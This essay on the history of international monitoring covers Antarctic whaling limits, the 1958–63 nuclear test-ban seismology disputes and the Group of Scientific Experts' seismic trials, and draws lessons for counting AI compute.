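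Suppose a whale population has a maximum growth rate (r) of 0.05 a year and a carrying capacity (K) of 200,000. Its surplus, the number of whales it adds in a year, is largest at a stock of 100,000, where it is 0.05 × 200,000 ÷ 4, or 2,500. If earlier hunting has left only 20,000 whales, the surplus is 0.05 × 20,000 × (1 − 20,000 ÷ 200,000), or 900. A quota of 2,500 would then shrink the stock by 1,600 in the first year. The smaller stock would add fewer whales in the second year, so the loss would grow. After ten years about 500 whales would be left, and the fleet would kill them in the eleventh. With a quota of 500, the same stock would have grown from the start.

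A population of 180,000 also has a surplus of 900, so a steady catch of 900 whales a year is sustainable at either size. A government therefore cannot tell from the catch alone whether its whales are abundant or nearly gone. It would also need to know how long crews spend finding each whale, or have some other estimate of the stock.

The model leaves out age, sex and bad years, and real managers never know r or K exactly. It still shows that a quota once safe for a large stock can destroy a small one, and that every year of delay lowers the catch scientists can later allow.

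### The blue whale unit

The International Whaling Commission, created under a 1946 convention, set a single catch limit for the Antarctic in "blue whale units". One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. These ratios roughly matched the oil each species yielded, which suited companies selling oil, but they did not reflect how many whales of each species were alive.

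In this invented example, a fleet with a limit of 100 units obeys it exactly in both seasons:

| | Blue whales killed | Fin whales killed | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early season | 80 | 40 | 80 + 20 = 100 |
| Later season | 10 | 180 | 10 + 90 = 100 |

An official reading only the last column would see nothing wrong, although the catch of blue whales has fallen by seven-eighths and the fleet is killing more than four times as many fin whales. The unit also gave crews no reason to spare a rare species. A company could not have profited from hunting only the last few blue whales, but crews hunting fin whales still killed any blue whale they met, because it yielded twice as much oil as a fin whale for one chase.

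Antarctic whalers killed about 29,000 blue whales in the 1930–31 season and fewer than 1,000 in 1962–63, when they also killed more than 18,000 fin whales. The total catch that season was about 11,300 blue whale units, below the limit of 15,000, so the limit no longer restrained whaling.

Governments struggled to accept even this limit. Under the convention, a government that objected to a rule change within 90 days was not bound by it. HMSO's *Schedule to the International Whaling Convention, 1946* (1959), the British government's printed copy of the rules, records that Norway and others objected in 1958 when the commission kept the limit at 14,500 units. The whaling countries were also trying to divide the total into national quotas, but those talks failed in 1959, and Norway and then the Netherlands left the convention, according to *International Whaling Commission* (1959), a note in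 the journal *International Organization*. In 1960 the members suspended the Antarctic limit for two seasons, according to the Bureau of International Whaling Statistics' *International Whaling Statistics No. LII* (1963).

### The Committee of Three

At the same 1960 meeting, the whaling commission asked Kenneth Radway Allen, Douglas Chapman and Sidney Holt for advice. They were experts in population dynamics, the study of how animal numbers change, and had no official link with the Antarctic whaling countries. The commission promised to bring its catch limit into line with their findings by July 1964.

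The three used records of catches, whaling boats and the ages of whales to estimate each species separately. They concluded that fewer than 2,000 blue whales were probably left in the Antarctic, and that whalers were killing many more fin whales than were being born and surviving. They advised governments to stop the killing of blue whales and humpbacks, to replace the blue whale unit with a limit for each species, and to cut the fin whale catch sharply. They also forecast that, at current rates, the fleets would find only about 14,000 fin whales in 1963–64. The fleets killed just under that number.

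Governments discussed the reports in London in July 1963, at a meeting that *Some developments in Antarctic whaling, 1962–64* (1964) describes as the industry's most significant event of the year. They accepted part of the advice but kept counting the catch in the same units. The amended rules, reprinted in the US Marine Mammal Commission's compendium of treaties, cut the limit from 15,000 units to 10,000 and banned the killing of blue whales in most Antarctic waters, leaving open an area towards the Indian Ocean. The fleets caught only about 8,400 units that season, so the new limit did not reduce the catch.

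In 1964 members of the International Whaling Commission could not agree on any limit and missed their own deadline. In 1965, after the fin whale catch had collapsed, they accepted a limit of 4,500 blue whale units. They replaced the unit with separate limits for each species in 1972. In 1982 they adopted a moratorium on all commercial whaling, which took effect for most countries from about 1986, according to FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency. Norway objected to the moratorium and so is not bound by it.

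### Testing the failures against the halibut

The blue whale unit is the easiest of the failures to blame, and the comparison with halibut partly supports this. Thompson's skate was also a faulty unit, and the commission did not correct it for more than forty years. But it measured one species, area by area, and its error exaggerated a real decline, so a government that trusted it would have acted too strongly, if anything. The blue whale unit could understate a decline, because whalers could replace blue whales with fin whales in their catch. Whaling managers also used the same number as both the limit and the measurement, while halibut managers limited pounds of fish and used the catch per skate to judge whether the limit was low enough.

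Both commissions relied on industry data. Thompson later admitted that the early halibut logbooks came mostly from the better boats, which made fishing look more productive than it was. But halibut captains wanted the fishery to recover, and the staff could check the logbooks against their own tagging. Whaling scientists had less data to check industry reports against. The Bureau of International Whaling Statistics compiled the reports that whaling operators sent in, and some sent in little. *International Whaling Statistics No. LIII* lists four companies, in Spain and Peru, that supplied no data on the size of the whales they killed in 1963. In the 1950s Dutch scientists used gaps in the data to argue that nobody had proved a decline in fin whales. The Soviet government falsified its reports. Former Soviet biologists disclosed in the 1990s that its fleets had killed more than 48,000 humpbacks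 in the Southern Hemisphere while reporting fewer than 3,000.

Independent data help, but stock estimates can still be wrong. The International Pacific Halibut Commission now runs its own fishing survey because commercial boats vary their gear and choose their grounds (*2026 IPHC GTC Report*, 2026). Even so, its stock estimates in the 2000s repeatedly turned out too high, and it set higher catch limits than it would have with the later figures. The Pulitzer Center has since reported the lowest halibut harvest in more than a century.

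The right to object did more to undermine whaling limits than the full veto that Canada and the United States each held did to undermine halibut rules. If either country vetoed a halibut rule, neither fleet was bound by it. A whaling government that objected freed only its own fleet, which gave its rivals a strong reason to object as well. Under the halibut treaty, only outsiders such as the Thorland and the foreign trawlers could fish freely while others were bound, and they did the treaty the most damage.

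The Committee of Three's lack of authority cannot by itself explain why its advice failed, because the halibut scientists had no power to decide either. Thompson's staff advised, commissioners proposed, and two governments approved. Halibut fishermen had asked for regulation before the research started and expected to keep fishing the same coast. Whaling companies had expensive ships to pay for and hunted animals that breed slowly. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that if whales increase by at most 5% a year and money invested elsewhere earns more, a company can maximise its profits by killing the whales now and investing the proceeds. Better estimates of the stock would not have changed that calculation.

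### What carries over to compute

The sustainable-yield formula does not apply to compute, because chips do not reproduce. A late limit on compute would therefore not reduce the number of chips that governments could safely allow, whereas delay reduced the safe catch of whales.

The lesson about units applies most directly to AI compute. If a total combines different things at fixed rates, their owners can swap one for another without changing the total. A total in H100-equivalents would have this weakness if some kinds of chip, or some uses of them, turned out to be more dangerous than others. A joint body could avoid the whaling commission's mistake by publishing the count for each type of chip beside the total.

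Halibut fishing also shows why it matters what a limit counts. In 1983 and 1984 crews switched to circular hooks, which caught about 2.2 times as much as the old ones. Because the commission limited the catch, it could respond by shortening the season, in places to a few 24-hour openings. If it had limited only the number of hooks, the catch could have more than doubled without anyone breaking a rule. Compute is more like the hooks than the fish, because developers use it to produce capable AI systems and keep learning to produce them with less.

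Data-centre owners know how many chips they have, so the main risk with industry data is false reporting rather than the poor estimates found in fishing. The nearest precedent is the Soviet whaling fleet, whose managers had true figures and reported false ones. The remedy is a second source of numbers that the owners do not control. A right to object to a limit, and so be exempt from it, would probably do even more harm than it did in whaling, because an exempt state could gain a military or commercial lead over the states that kept to the limit.

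## What went wrong when experts were asked in 1958 whether a nuclear test ban could be monitored?

In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva, agreed that states could monitor a ban on nuclear tests, and estimated how well. They had more influence than the scientists who counted whales, whom governments mostly ignored, because the nuclear powers opened treaty talks on the basis of their report about ten weeks later. In January 1959 the US government announced that the report's most important figure was too optimistic by a factor of four. The announcement soured the talks, and the new figure later turned out to be less accurate than the original.

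### Why underground tests were the hard case

A nuclear explosion in the open air produces sound, a burst of radio waves and radioactive dust that the wind carries across borders. If engineers bury the bomb deeply enough, the dust stays underground, and only the shaking of the ground reaches distant monitoring stations. Earthquakes also shake the ground, and about ten a day produce waves as strong as those from a small underground test, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996).

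Scientists had to detect a signal and then identify its cause. In 1958 they agreed on only one method of identification, called first motion. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the first wave to arrive should lift the ground at every station. An earthquake should lift it at some stations and lower it at others. One clear downward movement is therefore enough to rule out an explosion. Upward movement at every station is much weaker evidence that there was one, because there may be no station where the ground moved down. Background noise also hides the first movement in weak signals. Any earthquake that this method could not identify would remain a suspected test and might require a site visit.

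The experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier, held in Nevada on 19 September 1957 (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, first announced that no instrument more than 400 kilometres away had detected it. After scientists protested, the commission raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording made in Alaska. But that recording contains many other signals of similar size from the same 24 hours, so a scientist who did not already know about the test could hardly have picked it out.

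### The Conference of Experts

The two governments disagreed about what the experts were supposed to do. The United States wanted a working system of controls before it signed a ban, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower wrote to Khrushchev that technical studies were "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Americans meant that the experts would find out whether a treaty was feasible, but Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would follow and the experts would settle the details.

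John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, said the American scientists would treat the matter as purely technical and need no political guidance, but politics still influenced the choice of delegates. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* describes the three American delegates as an opponent of a test ban, a moderate supporter and a neutral chairman, the physicist James Fisk. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included a senior diplomat. British, French and Canadian experts joined the Western side, and Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent their own delegations.

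The conference opened on 1 July. The Soviet delegates spent the first two days seeking a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded, and the Western side refused. The discussion then turned technical, but some of the technical claims had political motives. *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's CIA account of the conference, describes a long argument about whether to collect radioactive dust by aircraft. The Soviet experts insisted that ground stations were enough but could not produce data to support this. Scoville thought they were really worried about spying. After several weeks, apparently spent waiting for instructions from Moscow, they accepted flights over Soviet territory in Soviet aircraft with foreign observers on board.

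The number of monitoring posts depended on how small an underground explosion the network had to identify. Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 for at least five to record a clear first motion from 90% of events as strong as a 1-kiloton explosion. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land, including 15 to 20 in the Soviet Union, plus about ten ships. Each land post would have around ten seismometers and 30 specialists.

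Both sides accepted Penney's plan, but its smaller network was less capable. It would identify at least 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, but only a small share of those equivalent to 1 kiloton. The Soviet experts expected about 20 unidentified events of 5 kilotons or more each year, and the Americans expected about 100. The delegations agreed that inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites but disagreed on who could send them. The West wanted every unidentified event to lead to an inspection, while the Soviet Union wanted a veto.

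Before the conference, many American delegates suspected that the Soviet Union wanted a weak network so that it could test in secret. Scoville thought the talks were evidence against this. The Soviet experts had pressed for a network that could identify 1-kiloton explosions, and the Western side had suggested settling for 5 kilotons.

The conference ended on 21 August with a joint report that called an effective control system technically feasible. The next day Eisenhower proposed starting treaty negotiations on 31 October and offered to stop American tests for a year once the talks began. Edward Teller, a physicist who opposed a ban, complained that the experts had not considered deliberate cheating.

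### Hardtack II

In October 1958, just before the pause, the United States carried out a last series of tests, Hardtack II, which included seven or eight underground explosions (historians' counts differ). According to Richards and Zavales, only two of them, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at about 20, produced enough data to judge the Geneva network.

The strongest waves were only about 60% as large as scientists had expected from the Rainier data, and the first motion was harder to see at long distances. A working group of seismologists convened by the Air Force concluded that the experts' statements about 5-kiloton explosions actually applied to explosions of about 20 kilotons, though it admitted that its data were inadequate. Senior officials discussed this conclusion on 30 December, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.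 Fisk told them that the new data were considerably more reliable than Rainier's, but that further tests might move the estimates in either direction. The officials agreed that they had to reopen the question with the Soviet Union.

A modest change in signal strength mattered because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. If a 5-kiloton explosion produces weaker waves than scientists thought, they have to distinguish it from many more earthquakes. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. By the early 1970s seismologists had learned that the true figure for those two countries was about zero.

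American negotiators presented the new data to the Soviet delegation in early January 1959. The Soviet side called it "inadmissible" to bring technical subjects into a political conference and said it would work only from the experts' report. On 12 January, Dulles told Eisenhower that the change would look to the Soviets like "a breach of faith" (conversation summarised in Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

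Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, meanwhile asked a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner whether the network could be improved without adding manned posts. It met on 6 and 7 January. The State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* criticises the Geneva plan for relying mainly on first motion, and proposes four improvements:

- using about 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten
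- placing unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions
- lowering instruments into deep holes, away from surface noise
- studying surface waves, which spread along the ground like ripples on a pond

The panel estimated conservatively that surface waves alone could identify a quarter of the earthquakes equivalent to 5 kilotons or more. The government therefore had a list of promising remedies within days of telling the Soviet Union about the problem. But the remedies needed years of research, and negotiators could quote the 20-kiloton figure immediately. The panel also found that governments had neglected seismology. Before 1960 the United States spent about $0.7 million a year on basic seismological research. The panel's later report recommended about $18 million a year, which the government provided.

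A second dispute was about cheating. Physicists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that a large underground cavity could reduce an explosion's seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The Berkner panel thought a factor of ten was more likely. Soviet scientists asked why a country that wanted a treaty was working out how to evade it. The idea was sound in theory but hard to carry out. American engineers planned a cavity for a very small test in 1962 and had not started building it by 1965.

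### Two answers from the same data

The Soviet government eventually agreed to another technical meeting, in November and December 1959. The experts there disagreed about how large a seismic signal an explosion of a given size produces. Seismologists measure the signal by its magnitude, on a scale where each whole step means waves ten times larger. If Y is the yield in kilotons and M the magnitude, the two sides proposed:

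American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

The formulas differed mainly because the scientists chose different data. Stations between about 1,000 and 2,500 kilometres from an explosion record weak signals, because a layer deep in the Earth spreads the waves out. The Soviet scientists excluded these stations as unreliable and also excluded the smaller explosions, while the Americans used all the data. Richards and Zavales give the formulas that seismologists published decades later, after many more tests, for typical explosions in Nevada (M = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y) and at the main Soviet test site (M = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y). The table compares all four formulas, but only roughly, because methods of measuring magnitude changed over the years.

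| Yield | American formula, 1959 | Soviet formula, 1959 | Nevada, later formula | Main Soviet site, later formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.92 | 4.45 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 4.97 | 5.43 |

Small explosions in Nevada produced signals roughly halfway in strength between what the two sides had claimed. But the West mainly wanted to monitor Soviet tests, and those produced stronger signals than even the Soviet scientists had claimed. Nobody could have known this in 1959, because the Soviet Union had not yet tested a nuclear weapon underground.

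For a 1-kiloton explosion, the two 1959 formulas differ by just over half a step in magnitude, so one gives waves about 3.5 times larger than the other. This greatly changed the estimated number of earthquakes that scientists would have to tell apart from explosions. The 1958 conference had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Americans now put the number at 25,000 and the Soviets at 3,000.

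Every scientist took his own government's side, even on the quality of the American seismographs. Fedorov treated the 1958 report as a binding agreement and dismissed the new data as "views". The meeting ended without a joint conclusion, and each of the three delegations attached a separate statement to the record.

In March 1960, Soviet engineers set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, which gave an early clue about the stronger Soviet signals. They reported signals equivalent to those from a 5-kiloton nuclear explosion under Nevada conditions, about what seismologists would now expect. Albert Latter, one of the RAND physicists, refused to accept the claim because the Soviets had given no details to confirm it. A joint team of observers could have established whether it was true.

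### The treaty of 1963

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only those underground tests that produced a magnitude of 4.75 or more, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March, provided that both sides also temporarily stopped smaller tests. Under the later formulas, this limit would have been uneven, because a magnitude of 4.75 corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 at the main Soviet site. The two sides still disagreed about inspections. The United States wanted about 20 a year in the Soviet Union, which offered three. Hopes of settling the matter at a summit in Paris ended that May, after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

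American scientists did not correct their biggest mistake until 1962. They had estimated the number of Soviet earthquakes using records from only 1932 and 1936. Better records lowered the estimate for shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to 40, and for those above 4.0 from 600 to 170. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, conclude that the United States began to have adequate technical information for its negotiating position only that spring. Soviet experts had challenged the old numbers, and some Air Force scientists doubted them too. But the work was so secret that the mistake went uncorrected for years, as Burr and Montford relate.

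The United States asked for fewer inspections because there were fewer suspicious earthquakes to explain. President Kennedy was eventually willing to consider five or six a year, but Khrushchev would not go above three and then withdrew that offer. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It set up no monitoring network, because each country could watch for these tests with its own instruments. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but it did little to slow weapons development. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades.

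Nobody built the network the experts had recommended. Richards and Zavales compare it with later networks and conclude that it could have monitored explosions down to about magnitude 3, when the United States was asking for magnitude 4, at which the waves are ten times larger. Surface waves proved to be the best way to identify explosions. A study published in 1963 found that most earthquakes produced surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from comparable explosions.

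This verdict relies on hindsight. Seismologists learned much of what they know from the underground tests the treaty allowed, so the network would not have worked this well from its first day. But it would have recorded thousands of earthquakes, and American overestimates of their number would probably have been corrected before 1962.

### Too early, or too political?

One explanation for the failure is that governments asked for an answer too soon. The experts derived a precise threshold of 5 kilotons from one explosion, and the Soviet Union then treated that threshold as settled. Any correction was bound to look like a retreat from an agreement, especially one that came from a single government, used its own data and arrived two months into the negotiations.

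The other explanation is that opponents of a ban took advantage of ordinary scientific uncertainty. The AEC and the Defense Department had argued for continued testing in August 1958, before Hardtack II. On 23 December, when analysis of the new data was still at an early stage, the AEC cited the data in a letter proposing to ban only atmospheric tests for the time being. Eisenhower's science advisers thought, from the same data, that improvements could restore the network's effectiveness "or even better" it. The 1963 treaty came close to what the AEC had asked for. In April 1963, before the treaty negotiations, the US military chiefs had argued that the country could stay ahead only by testing in all environments, an objection that better seismic monitoring could not have resolved. They endorsed the treaty in August, on conditions that included an energetic programme of underground tests.

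But the scientific doubts were genuine. The science advisers, who generally favoured a ban, also thought that the underground section of the 1958 report needed significant changes. Hans Bethe, one of the ban's best-known supporters, helped present the cavity theory to the Soviet delegation. Barth found no instructions telling American scientists to stress disagreement, and no sign in the official transcripts that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments. But the transcripts may not show what the Soviet scientists believed. Harold Brown, an American adviser at the 1959 meeting, wrote that they accepted the cavity theory in private and denied it in the formal sessions.

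Weak data best explain why the talks went wrong in 1959. The talks still failed in 1962 and 1963, when the data were better, and the best explanation for that is political. By then American estimates had moved a long way towards the Soviet position, but Khrushchev objected to the inspectors themselves. He later wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Kennedy also doubted that the Senate would approve a complete ban. A more accurate report in 1958 would have removed the problem of weak data, but not these two political obstacles.

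The experts could still have limited the damage by planning for revisions. Their conference disbanded after reporting, so no joint body was responsible for updating the 5-kiloton figure when new data arrived. A permanent group, like the one governments set up in 1976 through a disarmament conference in Geneva, could have published a range instead of a single number and revised it on a fixed schedule. A one-off report on how well states can monitor AI compute would go out of date at least as easily, because a new chip or training method could make its figures wrong before negotiators finished using them.

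## How did scientists build the test-ban monitoring network before the treaty was negotiated?

The 1958 meeting of experts in Geneva lasted seven weeks. In 1976 governments tried again with a permanent body, the Group of Scientific Experts, which met there for twenty years. The group designed a worldwide seismic network and tested it in three trials, the first of them ten years before the negotiations that led to a treaty. The negotiators adopted much of the design.

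### A permanent group

Governments had sent experts to several meetings since 1958 to discuss how to tell a nuclear test from an earthquake. According to Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, left the last of these meetings, in July 1973, convinced that they would never produce anything concrete, because delegations only submitted papers on their own countries' research and then the meeting ended. Dahlman and Israelsson wanted the same experts to keep working together under a clear mandate from the diplomats. Sweden proposed this to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, a forum for negotiating arms control, which set up the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) on 22 July 1976. This is an insider's account, since Console, an Italian seismologist, attended the 1973 meeting and later belonged to the group.

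The experts had to specify a global network of seismic stations, the links for sending data, and the centres for processing it, along with the costs. Governments, not the experts, would decide how much doubt about compliance to accept.

Twenty-one member states of the conference sent experts to at least one of the first four sessions. They included the United States, the Soviet Union, allies of both, and countries outside the two blocs such as India, Egypt and Sweden. Six more countries took part by invitation, among them Norway and Australia. The Soviet Union missed the first session, where Romania was the only Warsaw Pact country present.

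The group had only two chairmen in twenty years, both Swedish. Ulf Ericsson served until his death in November 1982, and Dahlman took over in February 1983. Frode Ringdal of Norway was scientific secretary throughout. According to North and Stead's *The GSETT-3 Experiment and the Prototype International Data Center*, all members had to agree to every report, procedure and data format.

### Short readings and full recordings

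The group delivered its first report in March 1978. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of the Norwegian seismic institute by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, who all worked there, describes the plan. More than fifty existing stations would take part. Staff at each station would examine the day's recordings and write down a few numbers for every signal, such as its arrival time, strength and main frequency, which the group called Level I data. National offices would send these data to international data centres by telex, over a network that weather services already used.

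Analysts at the centres would work out which signals from different stations came from the same event, calculate where and when each one had happened, and send the resulting list to every country. A government that found an event suspicious could ask for the full recordings of the ground's movement, which the group called Level II data.

A few numbers are enough to locate an event because different kinds of seismic wave travel at different speeds. Suppose, in round figures, that the fastest waves travel at 8 kilometres a second and a slower kind at 4. Over a distance of d kilometres, the slower waves arrive later by:

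d/4 − d/8 = d/8 seconds

A gap of 50 seconds means the event was 400 kilometres away. One station can only place the event somewhere on a circle around it, but the circles from three stations cross at a single point.

Analysts need the full recordings to answer harder questions, such as how deep an event was and whether it was an explosion. But a telex line in the 1970s carried about 80 bits a second, so one megabyte of recordings would have taken more than a day to send. The Soviet Union and its allies also wanted to move slowly, and objections to a continuous exchange of full recordings lasted until the end of the Cold War.

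### The trial of 1984 and the Soviet change of mind

The group called its worldwide trials "technical tests", or GSETT for short.

| | GSETT-1 | GSETT-2 | GSETT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 15 October to 14 December 1984 | 22 April to 9 June 1991 | January 1995 to early 2000 |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | Planned: 58 primary, 93 auxiliary. At the end: 43 primary, 90 auxiliary |
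| Data | Short readings | Short readings and full recordings | Continuous recordings from primary stations, others on request |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington, Canberra | Arlington |

In 1984 the participants exchanged only short readings, which governments found the easiest part of the design to accept. They learned that they needed better equipment and more uniform procedures, because an analyst in another country can make little use of a station's readings if the station's staff measure signals in their own way.

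The group's 1978 plan was already becoming outdated. In 1985 NORSAR, with American funding, completed a new kind of station called NORESS, a small array of 25 seismometers spread over a few kilometres. A computer adds their recordings together. If the signal is the same at every seismometer and the background noise is unrelated, adding 25 recordings makes the signal 25 times larger but the noise only 5 times (√25) larger, so the signal becomes five times larger relative to the noise. On 28 December 1988 the Soviet Union set off an explosion of about 0.2 kilotons in Kazakhstan. Ringdal and colleagues know of only two stations outside the Soviet Union that detected it automatically, NORESS and the older, larger array beside it.

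The political change came in July 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. The Soviet ambassador, Victor Israelyan, told the disarmament conference that exchanging full recordings would make the system much more effective. Soviet experts began attending technical workshops outside Geneva, which they had not done for many years, and a delegation visited NORSAR in May 1987. In March 1989 the group published a new design in which countries would routinely exchange full recordings.

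### Four data centres, four lists

The group spent several years preparing its second trial. In late 1990 it tested the communication links, and 24 countries then took part in a week-long practice run, according to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament, the parent forum's new name.

The main trial covered 42 days of data in the spring of 1991. The group described several problems in its preliminary results to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). Stations reported about 65,000 signals, roughly a fifth of them after the deadline. More than half of the signals could not be matched to any event, partly because national offices had sent in many weak local ones. About half of the stations were in or near Europe, where they picked up many quarry blasts, and very few stations were in Africa or South America. The final lists of events were usually a day or two late, and occasionally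 fifteen days or more.

The four data centres also disagreed about which events had occurred. Although they exchanged their lists every day, only about 40% of the events in the final lists had been reported by all four centres, and about 60% by at least three. Having centres in both Moscow and the Washington area presumably appealed to the two governments, because neither government had to rely on the other's analysts. But reconciling the results was so complicated that the group decided a future system should have one centre.

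NORSAR estimated that the network could detect nine out of ten events worldwide only at magnitude 4.7 or above. An event of that magnitude corresponds to an explosion of about 9 kilotons in Nevada, or about 2 kilotons at the main Soviet test site, by formulas seismologists later published. A government could not have relied on this network to detect small tests everywhere.

Unlike the American–Soviet dispute of 1959, the disagreement between the data centres did no political harm, because no treaty depended on their results. Scientists could admit that the centres' lists did not match and then change the design.

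### A single data centre

The third trial began full operation on 1 January 1995 with one data centre, in Arlington, Virginia. Primary stations sent their recordings continuously, and the centre requested recordings from auxiliary stations when it needed them to locate an event more accurately. The United States paid for the centre, which had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year.

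The programs from 1991 were not good enough for this job. They started from a guess at an event's location and then searched for signals that fitted it. Ringdal and Kværna had developed a method that needed no initial guess. A computer covers the globe with a grid of about 2,500 points. For each point and each moment, it calculates when waves from an event there would reach every station, and counts how many stations recorded a signal at the predicted time. If enough did, it adds an event to the list. The centre began using a version of this method in March 1996.

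The two Norwegians used a similar approach to estimate the largest explosion that could have happened at a given place and time without being detected. Governments can use this estimate to judge how much monitoring might have missed, which they cannot do from a list of detected events. A body that counts AI chips could likewise publish an estimate of the largest data centre that could exist without appearing in its count.

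Analysts still had to correct the computers' work. North and Stead, who worked at the centre, report that analysts rejected about half of the events the programs proposed and added by hand about a tenth of the events in the final bulletin. In May 1996 two teams analysed the same data independently and differed mainly over events near the limit of what the network could detect. In July the staff tried using much more data from auxiliary stations, which brought only minor improvements. They could not have learned either result from a design on paper, and the July trial suggested that extra auxiliary data would not be worth much money.

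The staff published a bulletin for every day of the five years except 8 to 14 May 1995, when the database failed. China carried out a nuclear test on 15 May. If China had tested a week earlier, the shared bulletin would have had no entry for the explosion, although governments with their own instruments could still have detected it.

### From the trials to the treaty

In 1994, governments began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Their mandate, reprinted in the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1995), required them to take the group's work into account. That March, members of the group presented their plans for the third trial, and the negotiators realised they could save a lot of money by taking over the trial's data centre. The treaty's 50 primary seismic stations came largely from the trial. The negotiators also asked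 the group to propose auxiliary stations, and adopted a slightly altered list of 120.

Parts of the monitoring system were still undecided. On 30 November 1994 the United States, Canada, Australia and Russia each submitted their own ideas for it, while China proposed monitoring by satellite. The negotiators left satellites out because of the cost. Peter Marshall, a British expert, chaired the committee that worked out the overall system, and many of its members also belonged to the Group of Scientific Experts.

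Seismic stations make up 170 of the 321 monitoring stations in the treaty. The other 151 use methods that the group had not prepared:

- 80 stations collect radioactive particles, and some also collect radioactive gases
- 60 record infrasound, which is sound too low for people to hear
- 11 detect sound waves travelling through the oceans

A few countries had experience with these methods but had shared little of it. Experts had to establish what the methods could do while diplomats were already negotiating about them.

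Seismic monitoring was still well ahead of infrasound and ocean monitoring in 2000, when the Arlington centre handed over its work to a new one in Vienna. The Arlington centre had been publishing worldwide seismic bulletins since 1994, but had processed infrasound only since April 1998. The first infrasound array for the treaty network had been sending data for less than a year, and only three of the 11 ocean stations were operating. North and Stead attribute the slow progress with both methods to a shortage of data.

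Ringdal (1996) credits the group with much of seismology's lead over the other methods. This is plausible, but Ringdal was the group's secretary and not a neutral judge. Seismologists also started with far more stations, because scientists all over the world already studied earthquakes.

The group's full title referred to measures "to detect and identify seismic events", but in 1991, after fifteen years, it reported that it had not yet addressed how to identify their sources. During the negotiations, Australia proposed that the data centre include automatic preliminary identifications in its bulletins. The negotiators left the final judgment to governments. Staff in Vienna locate events and screen out those that look natural, but do not declare that a state has carried out a nuclear test.

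This division of labour probably made the centre easier to accept, because no government had to let foreign officials decide whether it had broken the treaty. It also favours countries with good seismologists. Norway asks NORSAR for a detailed assessment of each suspicious event, while a country without such an institute has only the shared data and bulletins.

### Why the group succeeded

The group's former leaders give most of the credit to scientists and institutions in many countries, which contributed large resources. They also cite the group's long mandates, its freedom to choose its leaders and manage its work, and its official link to the diplomats. They are judging their own achievement, but readers can compare their explanations with what happened.

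The evidence for continuity is strong. In 1991 the group was still working under its mandate from August 1979, and by then it had replaced its telex-based design with one for full recordings. It then gave up the idea of several data centres.

Many countries contributed, but not equally. The United States paid for the Arlington centre and for many of the links from foreign stations. ARPA, an American defence research agency, had also financed Norway's arrays. NORSAR could not afford to host a data centre in any of the trials. In November 1993, as governments prepared to negotiate, the US Congress decided that ARPA should stop concentrating on arrays because the technology was mature. ARPA later proposed that Norway take over three of the arrays and pay for them, and NORSAR had to find new funding. A joint body that depends on one member's money can lose that funding for reasons unrelated to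 its work.

The group's link to the diplomats gave it a direct route into the negotiations but also let governments hold the experts back. Ringdal and colleagues believe that trust among the members helped them settle questions about the third trial easily, and they also credit the political climate. The order of events suggests that politics mattered more. Soviet and Western scientists had worked together for ten years before 1986, yet the Soviet position changed only when the leadership did. Trust probably helped the scientists move quickly once their governments allowed it.

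Seismologists tested their system mainly on natural earthquakes, which happen every day and which no government has a reason to hide. They could therefore try out the stations, links and data centres on real signals without anyone revealing military secrets. A rehearsal for compute would be harder because it would need real AI data centres, whose size and equipment a company or government may want to conceal. States could begin with a few sites volunteered by their owners. They would learn whether two teams count the chips in the same building in the same way, but very little about how to find undeclared buildings.

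### A working network without a treaty in force

The group's first report was ready for a United Nations special session on disarmament in May 1978. The negotiations that produced the treaty began sixteen years later, after the Cold War had ended and the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain had stopped testing. The experts' preparation helps explain why the treaty has such a detailed monitoring system, but it did not make governments willing to negotiate.

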